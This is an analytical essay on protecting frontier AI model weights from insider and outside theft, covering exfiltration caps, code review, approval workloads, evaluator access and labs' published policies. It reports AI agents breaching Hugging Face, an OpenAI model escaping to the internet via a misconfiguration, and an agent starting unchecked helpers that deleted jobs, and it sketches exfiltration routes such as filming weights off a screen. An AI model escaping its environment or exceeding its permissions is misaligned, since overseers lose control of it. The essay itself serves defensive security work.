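Copying a checkpoint is the only task that moves whole files. A lab may need to do it when it opens a new site or changes its hardware. A researcher who only wants a version that colleagues can't change can have the storage system freeze the checkpoint instead of copying it.

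### Activations take up more space than the model

Activations are the numbers that a model's layers pass along as it processes text. Interpretability researchers use them to work out how a model reaches its answers. If a model has 100 layers and each passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, saving all of them takes about 1.6 megabytes per token. A million tokens, roughly the text of several novels, produce 1.6 terabytes, which is more than the invented lab's one-terabyte model.

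A cap that stops the weights from leaving therefore stops the raw activations too. Under a cap of one megabit per second, a day's allowance would cover the raw activations for about 6,600 tokens, or 5,000 words. That is why Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability work inside the weight enclave.

| What leaves the enclave | Size for a million tokens | Time at one megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
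| All activations | 1.6 terabytes | 152 days |
| Activations from one layer | 16 gigabytes | 36 hours |
| One score per layer for each token | 200 megabytes | 27 minutes |
| The average activation at each layer | 1.6 megabytes | 13 seconds |

A score might measure how closely an activation matches a pattern the researcher associates with, say, deception. The researcher has to choose the pattern before the job runs. If the researcher has a new question after seeing the scores, they have to submit another job, but the model doesn't need to run again if the enclave has kept the raw activations.

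Results can also carry information about the weights. Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that activations and gradients make it easier to work back to a model's parameters, and potentially to its weights. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 5, then adds the products. Its gradient with respect to the inputs, which is how much the output changes as each input changes, is (3, 5), the same numbers as its weights. Recovering a large model's weights this way is much harder because its gradients mix the effects of many layers.

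The cap still limits this kind of theft. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million weights, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each. To solve for those weights, a thief would need the matrix's input and output activations for at least 8,192 tokens, or 268 megabytes. Using activations disguises the theft but takes at least as much data as copying the weights directly.

### The ban on interactive coding

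Interpretability researchers often work interactively, typing a line of code, looking at the result and then deciding what to type next. The SL5 draft bans this inside weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run.

The argument for the ban is that nobody else reads what a researcher types before it runs. One person could write a few lines of code that compress the weights and send them out slowly among ordinary results. The outbound cap would delay a heavily compressed copy by only a few days. If another person has to review and sign the code, the thief would need either an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

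The cost depends mostly on how long testing and signing take. Suppose a researcher tries 30 ideas in a row, each of which takes three minutes and depends on the last result:

| Wait for testing and signing | Time to finish 30 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 31.5 hours, or four working days |
| 1 working day | Six weeks |

Automated tests might keep the wait to ten minutes, but careful human review would probably take longer. Researchers could recover some of the lost time by running many variations at once, such as testing all 100 layers of a model instead of guessing which one matters.

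A better remedy may be a signed program that treats the researcher's choices as data. The researcher picks the prompts, layers and edits from a menu, and the program runs at once because its code hasn't changed. This appears to fit the draft, which lets systems outside the enclave send requests to approved programs inside it. But researchers will keep asking for more options, and if the menu becomes flexible enough to express any calculation, it will be a programming language and they will be coding interactively again.

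Debugging raises a similar problem. When a program crashes, engineers often save the contents of its memory for analysis, and on a machine running a model those contents include weights. A lab could avoid this by reproducing the fault on a dummy model, which has random numbers in place of the real weights. The dummy uses the same amount of memory and runs at the same speed, but is worthless to a thief. Engineers could use it to find most crashes and slowdowns. They would have to investigate faults that depend on the weights' values, such as a rounding error that garbles the model's answers, inside the enclave through logs in an approved format.

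The ban would therefore do little harm to a company that only runs a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility for this purpose and says it could be built today with proven technologies. Its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people can enter. RAND accepts that these constraints rule out many uses and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Interpretability researchers need software they can change, because they seldom know a day ahead what code they will want. If the ban slows their work too much, a lab may know less about the model it is protecting, which would harm safety as well as the lab's business.

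### Forty-two hours of approvals a day

Suppose 50 researchers each make ten requests a day that need a second person's approval, and each request takes five minutes to review. The reviews would take 50 × 10 × 5 = 2,500 minutes a day, or about 42 hours, which is full-time work for more than five people. If all 200 researchers at the hypothetical lab worked this way, the lab would need about 21 full-time approvers.

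The SL5 draft would concentrate this work in a small group, because it requires a custodian to take part in every approval involving weights. With ten custodians, requests from those 50 researchers would take up more than four hours of each custodian's day. If approvers take 20 minutes to respond on average, each researcher also has a request pending for over three hours a day, though the researcher can do other work in the meantime.

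A lab can cut the number of reviews in several ways:

| Arrangement | Reviews per day | Approver hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every request | 500 | 42 |
| Use pre-approved templates for 90% of requests | 50 | 4 |
| Give each researcher one grant a day instead of ten | 50 | 4 |
| Move the 80% of requests that are for debugging to smaller models | 100 | 8 |
| Move debugging, then use templates for 90% of the rest | 10 | Under 1 |

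A template is a job that reviewers have approved in advance, with a few blanks for the researcher to fill in. For example, a template might run a chosen set of prompts through the model, average the activations at chosen layers, and return at most one megabyte. If two reviewers each spent a full day checking it, that would take as much time as 192 ordinary reviews. The 50 researchers generate more reviews than that in half a day. But anyone who can use a template could exploit a flaw in it. Someone could also write a script to run the same harmless job thousands of times, so the lab needs a daily limit on how much data each person can take out through all templates combined.

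Longer grants are simpler but keep access open for longer. If each of the ten daily requests opened access for 15 minutes, the account could read the weights for two and a half hours a day. With a single eight-hour grant, a thief who broke in at a random moment would be more than three times as likely to find access open.

Working on smaller models first is probably the easiest improvement, since nobody needs approval to experiment on a model that isn't worth stealing. The SL5 draft keeps lower-risk models outside the enclaves, where staff can run code that hasn't had full human review. Once the code works, the researcher submits it to run on the protected model. Tests on a small model can show that the code runs, but not that a large model behaves the same way, so the final experiment still has to run inside the enclave.

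### Requests from AI agents

AI agents can send far more requests than people can. If each of the 50 researchers directed 20 agents, and each agent made ten requests an hour around the clock, they would make 240,000 requests a day. Reviewing a day's requests at five minutes each would take 20,000 hours, or the work of 2,500 people on eight-hour shifts.

OpenAI's AI systems sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, and people remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). A lab could handle agents' requests similarly. Software would reject any request that didn't fit a template, a model would read the rest and stop suspicious ones, and a human would decide on any request to move weights or change the rules.

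The model that reads requests should be able to refuse them but not to approve a release of weights, because it may share the requesting agent's weaknesses. If someone corrupts a model that can only refuse, it may waste researchers' time, but it can't give a thief anything the other controls would withhold.

The lab can then limit how much each request returns and have people check a random sample. If every request returns at most 40 kilobytes, the 240,000 daily requests add up to at most 9.6 gigabytes, which fits under a cap of one megabit per second. Stealing even a heavily compressed 10-gigabyte copy of the model would take 250,000 requests. If people checked 460 requests a day, which would take about 38 hours of work, they would see about 480 of the thief's requests before the copy was complete. Even if they recognised only one in a hundred as suspicious, they would have a better than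 99% chance of catching at least one.

That figure assumes each check is an independent chance to notice the theft, but a disguise that fools reviewers once will probably fool them 480 times. It also assumes that no single request can return much more than 40 kilobytes, which matters because a person checking 460 out of 240,000 requests has only a 0.2% chance of seeing any particular one.

The SL5 draft avoids part of the problem by running agent-written experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. This works for experiments on small models or new training methods, but an agent that studies or retrains the protected model still needs code to run inside an enclave, after testing and signing. If 1,000 such programs arrived each day and a person spent half an hour reviewing each, the reviews would take 500 hours a day. In a lab close to automating its own research, human review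 could become the limit on the work the lab most wants to speed up.

### Where researchers have to sit

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean basing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

The SL5 draft offers a way around this by letting its isolated network extend to offices in other cities, such as San Francisco. But every place where staff can use the network has to be a Red Zone, with no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. These areas can have windows only where safety codes require them.

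In a Red Zone, the rule that custodians must escort everyone else could burden researchers more than the approvals do. If one custodian could watch five researchers at a time, 50 researchers would need ten custodians in the room all day. The lab could instead vet many more researchers as custodians, but that would enlarge the group whose members need no escort. The rule seems to suit a server room that few people visit better than an office where people work every day.

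Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, suggest two arrangements for outside auditors and researchers. One is a secure reading room, where people hand over their phones at the door and can't take paper or drives in or out, but can work freely inside. The other is a locked-down laptop that only displays work running elsewhere. It has no working ports, so data can leave only through the screen and keyboard.

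A thief who can run code with access to a model's weights could copy them by filming the screen. If the code drew the weights as black and white squares, four pixels on a side, on a standard 1,920 × 1,080 display, each image would hold about 130,000 bits. A phone that reliably captured ten images a second would collect 1.3 megabits per second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in about 71 days of continuous recording. Locked-down laptops therefore work best when the user can't write code that has access to the weights, or when the laptop stays in a room without phones.

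### Outside evaluators

Developers also ask outside organisations to test their models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safety measures. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report by the British defence think tank RUSI, describe three levels of access, which they take from Charnock and colleagues:

- AL1, or black-box access, lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers, with only basic documentation.
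- AL2, or grey-box access, adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of output tokens, and the ability to fine-tune the model.
- AL3, or white-box access, covers the weights, activations, gradients and training data, along with detailed documents about how the developer built the model.

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say most outside evaluations rely on black-box access. With this access alone, evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts, and their choice of prompts can bias the results. They may also misjudge why the model answered as it did. Charnock and colleagues say white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but carries the most serious security risks.

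Hurel and colleagues compare those risks by type of access. They rate the risk of model theft as high for read access to a model's internals and medium for ordinary prompting, which lets someone collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. They judge write access the riskiest overall because it lets an attacker tamper with the model's behaviour or remove its safety training, but they rate its theft risk as medium. They based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, and describe them as indicative. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts.

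The Meta and Mistral leaks both began with partners who had legitimate access. Volkov and colleagues expect developers to respond to such leaks by giving outsiders only an interface. They argue that this would prevent leaks but restrict research too much, because interpretability work is almost impossible without gradients.

Evaluators can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that they can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that returns internal data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator at AL3 could therefore read activations, calculate gradients and inspect weights in a session that allows no export. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that include protected hardware, environments without export, session logs, vetting of evaluators and passwords that expire automatically.

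Expiry matters because an evaluator's account may otherwise stay active after the contract ends. Anyone who steals its password then has the evaluator's access, and the evaluator may no longer be watching the account. Evaluators who can reach the weights count as insiders until their access ends.

Working on the developer's machines can also make evaluators less independent. A developer that reads the session logs can see which tests the evaluators ran and could train its next model to pass them. The two sides could avoid this by giving the logs to a third party, which would open them only if it suspected a theft.

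Hurel and colleagues found no international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models, so each developer and evaluator must negotiate their own terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "sufficient access" for independent evaluators, including access to internal components where appropriate, but researchers disagree about what is sufficient. Evaluators who find the terms too strict may have to test the model less thoroughly or not at all.

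### Speed against security

OpenAI staff began raising security concerns with executives and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Three people familiar with the company's practices also said that employees often modified the isolated environments used for testing models, and that those changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

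Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Responding to the employees' concerns, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. One person told Reuters that in August an OpenAI executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on improving its security infrastructure. If so, OpenAI did give up some speed, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

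In November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced another "security sprint" with Cathedral Systems, a startup whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences.

Others think developers can build security around the way researchers work. Thiergart and colleagues aim for both strong security and "operational effectiveness", so they leave room for quick experiments outside the enclaves. Hurel and colleagues describe secure access as the infrastructure that makes evaluation and innovation possible.

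In September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models used a misconfiguration to get onto the internet for a short time. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October with tighter controls and no internet access during frontier training, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. InfoCom reported that OpenAI built a large indexed collection of stored web pages so that training tasks that rely on them could continue. In September, an OpenAI security engineer had said that disconnecting the models was harder than critics supposed, because training draws on many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and change the training environments.

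No published study appears to measure how much controls on weights reduce research output. Volkov and colleagues ask whether working in a secure room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten, and leave the question to future work. A year's work would take 15 months at the low end and ten years at the high end, a range too wide to settle whether a lab should adopt the rooms.

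The most comparable figures come from OpenAI, which wrote in August that its new safeguards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. A significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring the models used about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. These measures mainly keep models from breaking out, so they are only a rough guide to the burden of keeping employees from copying weights. Much of the delay came from rebuilding systems already in use, which suggests that a lab could save time by building in the controls from the start.

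A lab could get better figures by introducing the controls one team at a time and comparing how long each team takes to get from an idea to a result. It would have to pick the teams at random, because the first teams to volunteer would probably be those whose work the controls disrupted least.

Even a modest delay matters more to a company if its rivals don't face the same one. Adler doubted that cutting off data centres would improve security enough to justify the burden for a company acting alone. But companies don't always act alone. InfoCom reported that Anthropic had begun restricting internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change.

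## What AI companies and draft standards require

No leading AI developer appears to publish a collusion threshold, the minimum number of insiders who would have to work together to copy a model. Outsiders have to infer it from which insiders the developer says it can stop and which rules it says it enforces. A company that promises protection only against people who don't already have access to the weights can keep that promise even if one insider could copy them alone. Its actual controls may be stricter, but outsiders can't hold it to more than it promised.

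### Anthropic's two classes of insider

Among AI companies, Anthropic has probably published the most detail about its controls. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including two-party authorization. Anthropic hadn't yet determined that the model needed this much protection, but adopted the controls early to test and refine them. They were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic listed defences against "more sophisticated insider threats" as work still to do.

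Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May, set out whom the controls had to stop. The policy is a voluntary public commitment about catastrophic risks. Its list of attackers included criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees, but Anthropic then narrowed the part about employees. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces the wording in a post from that November, Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*:

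- Basic insider risk comes from any insider who, in the policy's words, "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". Anthropic undertook to control this risk.
- Sophisticated insider risk comes from anyone who has standing access to those systems or can ask for temporary access. Anthropic put this out of scope, along with insiders whom a state has compromised.

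Anthropic classifies an insider as "sophisticated" based on access, not skill. A new hire who can request an afternoon's access is a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the marketing department who can't request it is a basic one. An employee who could request access but hasn't yet done so fits both definitions, though Anthropic presumably meant to exclude that person too.

All 200 researchers in the hypothetical lab would fall outside the commitment in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic promised that an employee outside that group couldn't take the model alone, but it promised nothing about anyone inside the group, so the implied threshold for them is one person. These researchers are the people two-party authorization is best suited to stop, and Anthropic was using that control without promising that it would stop them.

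Until May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why the company widened the exclusion. For models that could help people make weapons, Anthropic reasoned that the danger comes from large numbers of people using them without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets around the safeguards) than through theft, and thought the few employees able to steal a model hardly change the risk. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic was mostly concerned about the AI sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

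The weapons argument holds if the thief keeps the model. It is weaker if the thief publishes it, because a single employee could then give everyone a copy without safeguards. Few people own hardware that can run a frontier model, but they can rent it. The research argument depends on who the thief works for, since a rival or a state could use a stolen research model to build its next one.

### Whether data-centre staff are insiders

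Claude also runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the 2025 policy left it unclear whether their employees counted as insiders. Habryka argued that they didn't, and that Anthropic was therefore probably in breach of its own policy:

1. Anthropic promised to hold off corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at cloud companies.
2. Claude's weights sit in a large number of ordinary data centres that those companies run.
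3. With a senior executive's backing, a team there could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers, for example by making small changes to the access logs.
4. Given that access, a competent team could extract the weights. Habryka took Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference as a sign that most data centres lacked the protections to prevent this.

Habryka didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year.

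Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether Anthropic was confident that the cloud companies couldn't extract the weights even with an executive's approval. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. That doesn't answer the question, because if the exclusion covers cloud executives, Anthropic could apply its protections everywhere and still be unable to stop an executive from having the weights extracted.

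Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope. He thought a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, supported his reading, and he doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100.

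The number of people with access matters a great deal if any one of them could act alone. If each independently has a 0.1% chance of acting maliciously in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 7% among 75 people and 92% among 2,500.

Karnofsky disputed the estimate, saying he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He said he had been thinking of authorised access all along and, even after asking around, wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems. On his narrower reading, a data-centre technician who can touch the server but isn't permitted to read the weights isn't a sophisticated insider, so the technician is again one of the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but he said he didn't know all the details and that the judgement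 wasn't his to make.

Another participant in the discussion thought Habryka was confusing physical access with access to data. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its own staff can read what customers run on them, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Habryka replied that data-centre hardware still couldn't withstand someone with unlimited physical access. The TEE.fail attack, published a few weeks earlier, supports his point for Intel's and AMD's protections, but it didn't target Nitro.

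A technician who can read the weights out of a server counts as one potential conspirator, whether Anthropic calls the technician an insider, a supplier or a spy. The label only determines whether Anthropic has promised to stop them. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer text in the next version. In February 2026, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders in almost the same words as before, which left open whether the definition covers cloud staff.

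### The 2026 policy and roadmap

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

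Anthropic's list of recommendations for the industry has the strictest language on insiders. Once AI can replace a developer's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress, the list says the developer should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the most access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require limits on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is mainly about misuse inside the company, through internal tools or altered copies of a model. But internal rules can't restrain someone who has stolen the weights, so a developer that followed the recommendation in full would have to make sure that stealing them took at least two people, even if one was the chief executive.

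Anthropic recommends security against outside thieves roughly equal to RAND's SL4 at the same stage. Developers that had all joined a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google hosts Claude and also builds rival models. If it joined such a regime, Habryka's objection about Google would formally no longer apply, even with no change to the servers.

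Anthropic's own plans for that stage put no comparable limits on executives. They draw on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. Three of the goals in the May 2026 version bear on weights:

| Goal | Target date | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of "moonshot" security research | 30 September 2026 | Explore unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers |
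| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Let AI search the records for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems |
| "Leveling up across the board" | 1 July 2027 | Complete a strong majority of the items on a list of security improvements |

Central records could help catch or deter a thief, but they wouldn't change how many people a theft would take. Anthropic moved the first phase of the moonshot research from May to September to concentrate on the general improvements. The two projects at that point were provable inference and a mock secure research environment.

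Anthropic also wrote that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The SL5 draft depends on such a network. In the same roadmap, Anthropic called it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its own recommendations call for much stronger security at that point.

### Anthropic's risk reports

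Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its risks every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls on weights. Besides the second approver and the outbound limits, they include these:

- Staff devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance.
- Only devices that Anthropic manages can sign in to systems containing weights.
- Cloud policies block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.
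- Privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour.
- Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials.

Most of these make a stolen password less useful. An employee using an approved laptop on an approved network satisfies nearly all of them, and an hour is long enough to move 4.5 terabytes over a 10-gigabit link. The second approver and the outbound limits are the main obstacles to that employee. Anthropic blacked out a note attached to the second-approver rule, citing public safety, so readers can't tell whether the note describes an exception.

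The second report came out on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic again left sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of attacks out of scope, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of defending against them. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems, so its statement about them is an informed guess. It also expects protecting model weights to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies and attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes comparatively more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

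*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in the spring, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key let them use the models but not copy them, and for about two weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Anthropic says nobody took any weights.

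In the second, less reassuring incident, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run for eleven months on the platforms where roughly 50,000 outside workers gave feedback on its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, and the February report hadn't covered the risk from those platforms. Anthropic concluded there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Controls on access to model weights could fail in the same way. The NSA had also reported security measures as finished when they weren't.

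ai.rud.is describes another gap, this one on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task there. The agent started helpers that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Missing logs also weaken the outbound limits, which depend on somebody noticing a slow theft.

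### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has been less specific about which insiders it plans for. In a June 2024 description of its research infrastructure, it said that access to storage accounts holding sensitive weights required approval from more than one party, and that its research network sent traffic only to addresses on an approved list. The published approval rule covers only storage accounts. If every other route to the weights had the same rule, at least two insiders would have to cooperate to copy them. The threshold in OpenAI's August 2026 redesign is a number of components, not people, and the company didn't say how many insiders it could withstand when it replied to employees' concerns about security.

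Google DeepMind ties its protections to RAND's scale. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend security at roughly these levels:

| What the model could do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | SL2 |
| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 |
| Automate AI research | SL4 |

RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a model that could help someone build a weapon might meet this framework's security requirement even if one engineer could copy it. The first version of the framework, from May 2024, dealt with insiders more directly. One of its levels would have stopped people outside the core research team from opening raw weights on their own authority, with exceptions for business need. That would have reduced the number of people who could steal a model alone, but any member of the core team could still have done it.

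Google also owns many of the data centres it uses. The technicians there work for the same parent company as the researchers, so the dispute over who is an insider hardly arises for Google's own models on its own servers.

### RAND's SL3 list and the SL5 draft

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, lists 262 controls for reaching SL3, the first of RAND's security levels that covers insiders. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's catalogue to counter 31 attack routes it considers highly feasible, and designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

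RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insider theft, but Anthropic can meet its similarly named ASL-3 even if one authorised engineer could steal the model. Protection will depend heavily on where each company applies the controls, which NIST's catalogue often doesn't specify. A company that exempts one awkward system could still leave one person able to copy the model, however many of the 262 controls it adopts.

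Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published their SL5 draft in March 2026, with 2028 or 2029 as the target for reaching that level. Anthropic's policy is based on which attackers the company thinks it can stop, while the SL5 draft is meant to stop a well-funded state that would routinely recruit or threaten employees. The draft therefore has to treat people with access as potential attackers.

Custodians are the most closely vetted of the draft's five tiers of staff, and one of them has to take part in any approval involving weights, so the implied threshold is two people. A thief who isn't a custodian has to corrupt or deceive one, so the vetting matters as much as the approval rule.

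Vetting is also the measure a company is least able to carry out alone. A private employer can check criminal records and call previous employers, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has approached an applicant. The government help foreseen in the draft could include official clearances. These would suit AI labs in the United States poorly, since the government generally grants them only to citizens and the labs employ many researchers from abroad.

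The target date is also a problem. If AI automates research in early 2027, as Anthropic thinks possible, developers would have models valuable enough to justify a state's best effort to steal them at least a year before the draft's protections were ready. The draft is also not final, and no company has to follow it.

### What governments ask for

Governments have mostly built on the companies' own frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB-53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", and to follow what they publish. Developers must therefore address insiders, but they choose how strict their rules are, so a developer that publishes a weak rule and follows it has probably complied.

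The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, takes a similar approach to the most capable models. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or could reasonably get it. This goes further than Anthropic's 2025 promise, because the checks are mainly aimed at people with access. The code doesn't say how many people it should take to steal a model.

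Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. "Internal controls" is a broad term, so the standards could require a second approver for every copy of the weights, or they could deal mainly with who signs off on a model's release.

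The table gives the smallest number of insiders who could steal a model while the developer still kept to each document.

| Document | Fewest insiders | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 scope | 1 | People with access to the weights' systems are out of scope |
| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry | 2 | They cover all staff up to the chief executive, but Anthropic hasn't committed to them alone |
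| OpenAI's 2024 rule | 2 through storage | Other routes aren't part of the rule |
| Google DeepMind's framework, at SL2 | 1 | SL2 leaves insiders out |
| RAND's SL3 list | Probably 2 | Insider theft is one of its targets |
| SL5 draft | 2 | A custodian has to be one of them |
| EU code and California law | No number | The developer chooses its own measures |

### Who has checked

Nearly all public information about weight security at the leading companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's reports contain admissions it could have kept quiet, which is some evidence of good faith. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them, presuming that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). An honest report can still be wrong, as the missing filters showed.

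METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which is separate from the appendix on weights. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The result suggests that a similar test of the weight controls would also find vulnerabilities.

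Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a whole report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they see everything the law allows Anthropic to share. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing the company's board, has also been able to demand a review. The trust hadn't done so for the August report, according to The Next Web.

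Anthropic also has a third party check each year, but only on whether the company followed the policy's procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its report on time without learning whether one engineer can copy Claude.

At least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports, so some of them know what the redacted notes say. In July, Anthropic stopped sharing the full version with all its regular staff, partly because the company was growing and some details were too sensitive to circulate so widely. This is sound practice for keeping secrets, but it means fewer people could notice if a published description made the controls sound stronger than they are.
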